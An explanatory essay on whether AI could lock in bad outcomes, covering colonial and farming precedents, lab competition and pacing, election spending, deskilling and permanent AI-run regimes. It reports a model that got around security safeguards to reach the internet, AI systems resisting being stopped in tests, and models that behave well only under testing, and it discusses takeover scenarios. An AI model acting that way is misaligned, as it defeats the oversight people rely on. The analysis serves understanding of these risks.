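Clarke took the idea of using colonial history from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a few small European expeditions conquered huge regions within years, with technology only somewhat better than that of the people they defeated. He concluded that an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over. Readers objected that epidemics were a large part of why the conquests in the Americas succeeded, and Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Clarke wanted an example in which people lost control more gradually, so he chose New Zealand.

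Allan Dafoe, who has led work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, emphasises competition between societies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that most people's health and welfare probably declined between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Scholars who think people control technology often say that it merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts something that makes it stronger, others have to follow or risk losing their resources to that group.

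His main example is Japan. From the seventeenth century its rulers restricted the making of guns and most contact with foreigners, and the country fell far behind Europe in weapons. (Dafoe says that the Japanese forgot how to make guns, but gunsmiths went on making some.) In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and modern cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could from the West. Japan had been able to keep its restrictions for two centuries largely because it was hard to invade.

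Dafoe calls the more general danger value erosion. Where people can gain an advantage by giving up something they care about, such as privacy or equality, those who refuse fall behind. Competition doesn't always erode values. Customers will often pay more for a safer car, for example. Values are most at risk when sacrificing them wins a war or a market and the harm falls largely on other people.

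This argument differs from Clarke's, though both use farming. Dafoe thinks many claims of path dependence in technology are overstated, and that societies usually end up with whatever works best under competition. If he is right about farming, a different first step would hardly have mattered, because another group would have started to farm and grown stronger. For AI, this would mean that one company or country can achieve little by holding back alone, and that rivals would have to agree to hold back together.

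### When nobody needs you

Two works from 2025 draw on a different historical pattern, that powerful people treat others better when they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they cannot run without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep enough people willing to cooperate. If AI systems did this work instead, governments would lose much of their reason to care what citizens want. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

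Their evidence includes rentier states, whose governments rely on oil or similar income rather than taxes and tend to pay less attention to their citizens. This pattern is real but not universal. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, and in 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that oil wealth did not generally make countries less democratic over time. Institutions that people built while their government needed them may therefore survive after it stops needing them, which is a kind of path dependence. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so we can't infer from these cases what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

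Kulveit and colleagues also mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists and cultural organisations now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. They think human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position, flourishing but with little influence over what happens.

New Zealand may be a closer precedent for Kulveit and colleagues' argument than the examples they use. They write, correctly, that even the worst societies of the past still relied on people, but those societies did not always rely on the people they harmed. In Peru and the Congo, colonisers needed local people to dig silver and collect rubber. New Zealand's settlers wanted Māori land much more than Māori labour, and by the 1870s the colony could prosper without the people it had displaced.

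The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also expects the rich and powerful to lose their reasons to support schools, welfare and democracy once machines can do the work. He worries more about the people who own AI than about AI escaping human control. He presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome in which a few companies dominate the world economy and most people's abilities collapse. He calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent.

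The comparison is based on how people acquire skills. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals and traditional work, so young people lost the adults they would have learned from. Carvalho thinks AI could start a similar decline in skills without force. In 2023 the program AlphaCode 2 beat 85 percent of entrants in programming contests, while the previous version had matched the average entrant. Hearing this gives a student less reason to learn programming. The next group of students may then be weaker, and the same program might beat 95 percent of them. Employers would use it more, and later students would have fewer skilled people to learn from.

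This precedent matches the result Carvalho fears better than it matches the cause. Many Indigenous children stopped learning from their parents because governments took them away, not because a machine could do the work better. The damage can also be partly repaired. Carvalho cites Dell's study of the Peruvian mita as evidence of lasting harm, but Dell found little sign of a gap in schooling by 2001. Carvalho also gives an example of people improving by competing with AI. After the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, professionals learned new strategies by studying its moves, and in 2023 a human player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

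Manheim (2026) bases its argument on transitions that harmed the people who lived through them. This argument doesn't depend on lock-in being permanent. If farming stunted people in parts of Europe for 6,000 years, as Macintosh and colleagues concluded, it was a disaster for about 200 generations, even though their descendants recovered.

### What three chosen cases can prove

Clarke looked for societies that had become stuck, which limits what he can learn from finding them. Imagine that we don't know whether his mechanisms lead to lock-in in 20 percent or 80 percent of the societies where they operate. If we picked three of these societies at random and all three were locked in, that would be strong evidence for the higher figure:

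0.8³ = 0.512, but 0.2³ = 0.008

The result would be 64 times as likely if the true figure were 80 percent. But someone who searches until he finds three locked-in societies will find them whichever figure is true, so his three examples aren't evidence for one figure over the other.

These cases can refute the claim that people would surely notice a harmful course and leave it. One society that noticed and could not leave is enough, such as New Zealand, where Māori organised against land sales for decades. The cases also show in detail how people lost the ability to change course, and we can ask whether the same could happen with AI even if we don't know how often it happened in the past. But they give no basis for estimating the probability that it will, and Clarke did not offer an estimate.

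There are also only three cases, and they are not fully independent. The settlers who took over New Zealand were farmers looking for land, and the country that sent them had grown powerful by burning coal. Colonial history has many more examples, but a fair count would include countries that kept their independence. Japan did so by rapidly adopting Western technology. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory and played Britain and France against each other, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. These countries had strong central governments and could buy or make modern weapons, so a powerful newcomer did not always win. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows whether people would be in the position of Japan or of Māori.

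### Choosing the right comparison

What history suggests about AI depends heavily on what one compares AI with.

| AI compared with | What it suggests | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Colonisers | People lose control to a more capable group | Colonisers were human and had their own plans |
| Farming | Dependence grows slowly without anyone planning it | Farming took thousands of years to spread |
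| Electricity | Society changes a great deal, but people stay in charge | Electricity cannot make decisions |
| CFCs | Governments can ban something harmful in time | CFCs had few uses and few makers |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a different comparison, electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades rather than suddenly, because companies have to reorganise their work, laws have to change, and people are careful where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to end up supervising AI systems, and they think people can keep control by choosing how to use them. Fast progress in the laboratory does not refute their view, which is about how quickly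 the rest of society changes.

If they are right, Clarke's first premise fails, since AI would not run most of the economy without people. But a normal technology can still lead to lock-in. Coal plants and petrol engines spread over decades under full human control, and they have been very hard to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could increase inequality and concentrate power. Slow change gives people more time to react, but farming shows that they may not notice when a technology is getting harder to give up.

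Carvalho rejects the comparison between AI and earlier machines, as do Kulveit and colleagues. When machines took over manual work, people could move to jobs that required more thought. Carvalho doubts there will be any jobs left to move to once machines think better than people do.

This reply also weakens the precedents that Carvalho and Clarke prefer, because the more AI differs from everything before it, the less we can learn about it from any precedent. Clarke's argument is especially exposed to this problem, since its third premise requires AI to be similar enough to the past and its fourth requires it to be different enough. He can avoid a contradiction by relying on causes rather than overall resemblance. If oppressive rulers had to show some restraint because they needed workers and soldiers, removing that need should make things worse, whatever else has changed. But then most of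 the support for his argument comes from the claim about causes, which the three cases only illustrate.

### Colonisers had aims of their own

The British in New Zealand wanted land, and they made plans, broke promises and fought to get it. An AI system that sets prices or assigns police patrols may not want anything in that sense. If so, it would not plan or fight as the British did, and people who changed their minds about using it could switch it off.

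Farming had no coloniser either, at least where local foragers took it up themselves, and their descendants still became dependent on it. If AI systems have no aims of their own, people could also supply them. A company that earns billions from an AI system will fight a law against it even if the system is indifferent, just as coal companies have defended power plants. In Carvalho's version, the whole struggle is between people. The New Zealand comparison then illustrates how the owners of AI systems could behave more than what the systems might want.

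If AI systems had aims of their own, they might be worse opponents than the British were for Māori. Māori eventually won redress partly by appealing to a treaty and to a sense of justice shared by many descendants of the people who had taken their land. Nobody knows whether such an AI system would respond to that kind of appeal.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual decline leave out resistance. He examines accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which each loss of human influence leads to further losses and hardly anything counteracts this. He thinks this treats people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over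 the use of AI. He also expects countries to respond differently, leading to many separate paths instead of one worldwide decline.

In a simple model, the share of decisions that people keep depends on whether they stay able to take decisions back from AI systems. Suppose that people make all the decisions at first, and each year they hand a tenth of those they still make to AI systems. If they also take back a tenth of the decisions that AI systems make, the two flows eventually balance and people keep half. But if their ability to take decisions back shrinks along with their share, then by the time they make only half of the decisions, they can take back only a twentieth of those that AI systems make each year. In that case, the human share drops below half after ten years, falls to about a tenth after 90, and continues towards zero.

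Jedlička is right that the model should include resistance, but resistance does not always succeed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The farm labourers had more success. Jedlička describes the direct effects of such revolts as often short-lived, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, judged that the Swing Riots kept threshing machines out of many districts for years. Māori resistance was far better organised than either, but Māori still lost most of their land.

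Kulveit and colleagues expect revolt to become less effective. Today, soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could detect a protest before it grew and would not need anyone's consent to suppress it. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and then had fewer protests.

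However, people may not wait that long. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI rather than its arrival. People who fear losing their work or their say in government might act while employers still need workers and governments still need human soldiers. He admits that societies that escaped such traps in the past may have been lucky, and that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about timing, because a revolt that could succeed while the army is still human might fail a few years later.

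## Are the same mechanisms at work in AI today?

When Clarke wrote in 2020, he could only guess how his five mechanisms would apply to AI. By early December 2026 there was some evidence on all five, but much of it shows only that the conditions for a mechanism exist. For example, two rival shops on the same street are a condition for a collective action problem, but the mechanism is at work only once a shop that would rather close on Sundays opens because its rival does.

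### Competition between AI companies

The clearest example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, had included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The third version of the policy dropped this promise in February 2026.

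Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Clarke's shopkeepers would reason the same way. But Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in response to what it expected its rivals to do.

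In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and future safeguards so demanding that no company could manage them alone. Competition is a convenient explanation for a company that earns more by moving faster. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

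Later events look less like a race. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed almost at once.

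On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

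A shopkeeper never gains by closing alone. These companies slowed down without waiting for each other, so either they accepted a loss or a short delay does them little harm. Some evidence suggests a loss. Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge a competitive disadvantage, and Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found customers who were uneasy about the slowdown. Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

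*Same Song, New Ticker*, the Tech Trenches newsletter that reports this claim, is sceptical about the latest delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November as usual. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down may suit the companies. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors want to see a route to profit.

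Anthropic is trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and he thinks only a law can make every company comply. If a company finished such a model every four months, the 14-day rule would stop it from using its best model to improve later ones about 12 percent of the time, and the proposed law would do so 50 to 75 percent of the time. A company might accept the shorter wait alone, but it would probably want its rivals to face the longer one too.

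The companies can't just agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law may treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, which would let each company know whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

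Competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real" but describes an opposing "Race to the Top". He asks engineers who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems faster.

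The dropped promise is fairly good evidence that the mechanism is already at work, at least through companies' fear of what rivals will do. The delays show that competition doesn't yet determine everything companies do, but they have lasted only weeks or months, and each company decides for itself when to resume.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, people in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First,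 has money from Anthropic and campaigns for stricter rules.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the congressional elections of November 2026 and the primaries before them:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
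| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known victory was over Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary in June. But Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so money alone can't explain his defeat. In November voters elected the legislators who wrote California's and Colorado's AI laws to Congress. Leading the Future also spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, usually a safe state for her party, and she lost.

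The industry seems to have noticed that its support could hurt a candidate. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested races in the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In an exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. People had also protested against data centres, partly because of their electricity bills. Jedlička expects this kind of resistance, though HR NEWS notes that few voters treat AI as a deciding issue.

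Campaign spending is an attempt to gain influence. Regulatory capture occurs only if officials start serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. In climate policy, Meng and Rode estimated how much lobbying lowered one bill's chance of becoming law. The election results don't allow a similar estimate for AI.

AI companies also face binding rules. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. This is evidence against complete capture, but GovAI points out that the companies' own voluntary policies served as a foundation for these laws. The laws may have spread good practice, or they may require little of the leading companies beyond what they already did. They would be stronger evidence against capture if they made a company do something it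 would rather avoid.

Leading the Future and its opponents are now fighting over whether a federal law should override state laws. If Congress passed a weak law that overrode state laws, the industry would escape the stricter state rules in one step. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Anthropic has faced accusations of capture too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that the company was spreading fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. In October 2026 a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part about overriding state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power over an issue as it gets more attention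 from voters.

The leak fits his argument, since publicity led Anthropic to promise changes. But public attention may fade, and the companies will still have reason to lobby. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future has already said it will spend money on the 2028 elections. The two networks also balance each other less than their budgets suggest. Both promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry, so much of this contest was between two parts of the same industry.

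### What nobody can yet measure

People can also disagree in good faith about whether AI is doing harm, because its effects are hard to measure. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The 19 percent figure is out of date because AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial still suggests that people may be unable to tell from their own experience whether a tool helps them.

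Studies of AI's effect on jobs also seem to conflict. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with other workers. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours in Denmark. Both results could be right, because a large effect on a small group may barely change the average.

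Biological weapons are the clearest case of ambiguity delaying action. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

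Anthropic added safeguards to its own models despite the uncertainty. The uncertainty mattered more when Anthropic wanted other companies and governments to act, because it had only a weak case for action. This is close to what Clarke meant by genuine ambiguity. Even a clear result might not have persuaded anyone, since governments were also worried about losing a technological race.

### When people and chatbots learn from each other

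Chatbots could also keep people from noticing a mistake by making everyone agree on it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen because language models learn opinions from people and then repeat them to other people. They define lock-in as one set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

Suppose you guess that a hill is 300 metres high, and you tell a chatbot this figure. The chatbot learns from you and other users, and later tells you that the hill is about 300 metres high. This makes you more confident, although the answer was partly based on your own guess. You then repeat the figure with more confidence, and the chatbot learns from you again.

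Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model with one AI system and N − 1 people, who all estimate an unknown quantity. Each of them regularly gets a new but imperfect measurement. The AI also learns what the people believe and gives each of them a combined estimate. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group is certain to end up with a wrong answer if

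(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side measures how strongly an opinion returns after going from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, it is 0.64, so the opinion returns weaker each time and new measurements eventually correct any mistake. With both weights at 0.12, it is 1.44, and the opinion grows so quickly that early errors outweigh everything people measure later. The final belief then depends on which errors came first, which is called path dependence.

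The weights probably fall as the group grows, so the threshold may be harder to cross than it looks from the case of 100 people, who need only discount each other's information about tenfold. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. In their main example, people never realise that the AI has been learning from them or compare notes with each other. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns from sources other than human opinions.

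They next ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a controversial question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulation is weak evidence about how real users behave, because no people took part and the copies were instructed to consult the authority and update their views.

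For the third test, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real messages from about 167,000 people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website. They measured how varied the ideas in these messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback loop exists, variety should begin to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

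On the researchers' main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for other influences, all six measures suggested that variety fell after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

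A new version might also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and people can write about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots. The study shows how a feedback loop could entrench a false belief and offers some signs of less variety, but it doesn't show that any false belief has become locked in. A locked-in false belief would also differ from Clarke's ambiguity, because people would no longer disagree.

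### Doctors without their AI

AI companies use their own systems heavily. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude writes most of the company's new code. Such figures are self-reported, and they don't measure how well the engineers could manage without AI.

Suppose one team still writes the 1,000 lines of code a day it always has, and AI adds 4,000 more. Another team used to write 1,000 lines a day but now writes only 200 and leaves 800 to AI. In both teams AI writes 80 percent of the code. If the AI stopped working, the first team could go on writing as much as before, while the second might be out of practice. But the first team could also struggle if it had promised customers work that needs 5,000 lines a day, much as a farming population could not return to foraging once it had grown.

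Medicine offers a more direct test of lost skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system.

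| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

All 19 doctors were experienced. If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the doctors missed them in about 6 more patients out of every 100, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5. The decline in detection remained when the researchers allowed for other differences between the examinations.

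*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical reasoning, found no other study that had directly measured this kind of deskilling. It also explains why the Polish result is only an early signal. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the result may partly reflect differences in patients or season between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the skill would keep declining or how quickly it would return with practice.

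The doctors' patients may still have benefited overall. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that in randomised trials, doctors consistently detected more growths while using AI, especially very small ones. It isn't yet clear whether the extra detection prevents deaths from cancer.

A made-up example shows how a useful tool could become hard to give up. A doctor finds adenomas in 28 percent of her patients. After she starts using AI, she finds them in 33 percent of patients when she uses it but only 22 percent when she doesn't. Overall, her patients are better off than before if she uses AI in more than about 55 percent of examinations. If the hospital then gave up the system, her patients would be worse off than before it arrived, at least until she regained her skill. That loss would be a switching cost that didn't exist when the hospital bought the system.

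If the decline was real, the Polish study is some evidence of the mechanism in one task. Such a decline is still far from dependence across a whole society. The doctors could still do colonoscopies without AI, and hospitals could require them to practise.

### Opposition from AI systems and from people

In tests, some AI systems have acted against their instructions or resisted attempts to stop them. This matters because a system that always gave way could never oppose a correction. But Clarke's fifth mechanism requires a sustained effort to stop people from taking influence back, by hiding problems or by fighting. New Zealand's government passed laws, raised loans and sent troops over many years to defeat Māori resistance. OpenAI, by contrast, could delay training when one of its models got around its safeguards. The behaviour seen in tests may be a precondition for sustained opposition,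 but people can still stop these systems.

Some people already oppose a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs one. He may be sincere, but Nvidia earns its money by selling the chips that AI systems run on, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders. Leading the Future's donors have a similar interest in defeating strict laws. This kind of opposition doesn't depend on what AI systems want.

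People might also give up influence willingly. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputes the reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Altman and Brockman also publicly favour keeping people in control, and want limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. If those in charge came to prefer a handover, everyone else could lose influence without any AI system having to resist human control.

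## Could AI make a bad outcome permanent?

If people handed authority to AI systems, or a few people used AI to seize it, the new order might still not last. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's other gods and gave his monuments names that described them as everlasting. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. The Nazis claimed their Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. Empires, religions and economic systems have all changed, which is a reason to expect that the effects of AI will eventually fade too.

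In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill discusses the objection that the effects of anything people do now, short of extinction, will "wash out". He replies that past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison doesn't show that history will settle, which depends on whether the causes of past change could stop.

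### What ended past regimes

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers why emperors and dictators could not keep their societies as they were. The causes he describes are much the same as those in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

| Cause of change | Past example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
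| Death and succession | Egypt's old gods returned after Akhenaten died | AI systems don't age, and people can copy them |
| Drifting values | Children reject some of their parents' beliefs | Original versions of an AI check later ones |
| Rebellion | Russian soldiers joined the protesters in 1917 | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |
| Outside rivals | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztecs | One power dominates the world |
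| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Eventually there is nothing important left to invent |
| Natural disaster | Droughts and epidemics weakened many states | Copies are spread widely and need no harvests |

Removing one cause would not make a regime last much longer. If each of the six has a 1 percent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime will last about 17 years on average. Without ageing it will last 20 years, and with only one cause left it will last 100. To last a million years on average, it would have to reduce the combined chance from all the causes to about one in a million a year.

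Real dictators fit this pattern. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially concerned about value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful people or AI systems might end up with many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AGI exists and costs no more than human labour, but their argument doesn't require AI far more intelligent than people.

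To make a bad outcome permanent, an institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo research, and they did not write down enough of their views for anyone to work out the answer. An AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with an institution's founders could keep answering new questions as they would have.

A computer can also correct errors by comparing digital copies. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need to keep copies in many places.

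Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI system's goals from changing as it learns. Suppose a constitution guarantees every person a vote, and centuries later people can make digital copies of themselves. An AI system has to decide whether each copy gets a vote, and its reasoning might gradually change how it interprets the rule's purpose. To check for this, the institution could restart the original version of the system and consult it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also give several copies of the original system the same facts in different orders and see whether they agree.

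A society that wanted to stay stable would still have to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new information. If it couldn't, it could ban troublesome arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology. The option of stagnating in this way makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years.

Next, the institution would need AI systems that enforced its goals without relying on human soldiers or officials. This assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability, their values could differ slightly from their makers', and a power without rivals could run slow and expensive safety checks.

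These checks could miss an AI system that behaves well in every test but badly in a situation that it can recognise and its testers can't simulate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system in unfamiliar situations and reading its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this, but nobody has done so yet.

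Automated enforcement could be expensive. By their estimate, renting computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using that much to watch each of eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's economic output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce that to about 6 percent of output. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The institution could probably manage with less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

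The last requirement is that no rival can overthrow the institution, so Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that it could then keep this position by producing as many loyal AI systems as it needed. They acknowledge that an alien civilisation might be stronger, but expect that humanity won't meet one for billions of years.

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Toby Ord puts the risk that one will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. AI systems should have a better chance, because they could use nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun.

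Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption are solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They focus mainly on what is feasible and only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to do it.

### From possible to likely

One argument for eventual lock-in is that a society needs to enter a permanent state only once. If the chance of this is 1 percent per century, it will probably happen within 10,000 years and almost certainly within 100,000. But the chance might fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if the chance became tiny and stayed tiny, the society would already have made itself stable in at least one respect. That is true, but a society that had permanently protected its freedom to change would be very different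 from a permanent dictatorship.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin with a modest attempt to hold on to power. A world government might secure its position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders would not need to want to rule for ever, or know how to, at the start.

He describes several technologies that could help them:

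- **Long lives.** If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with versions of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in power.
- **Designed successors.** A ruler could create AI citizens, and perhaps children, who approved of the regime. It would then have little need for surveillance.
- **Self-modification.** A believer could make his faith immune to evidence and remove any wish to undo the change.
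- **A lasting advantage for defence.** If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely, even if nobody ruled everyone.

Rapid growth could help one country become dominant. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine two economies on the same path of ever-accelerating growth, with one a step ahead of the other. At one point, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's, and one step later it is about 150 times as large. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would not have changed. A small lead therefore becomes decisive only if growth keeps accelerating and the rival can't copy the leader's technology.

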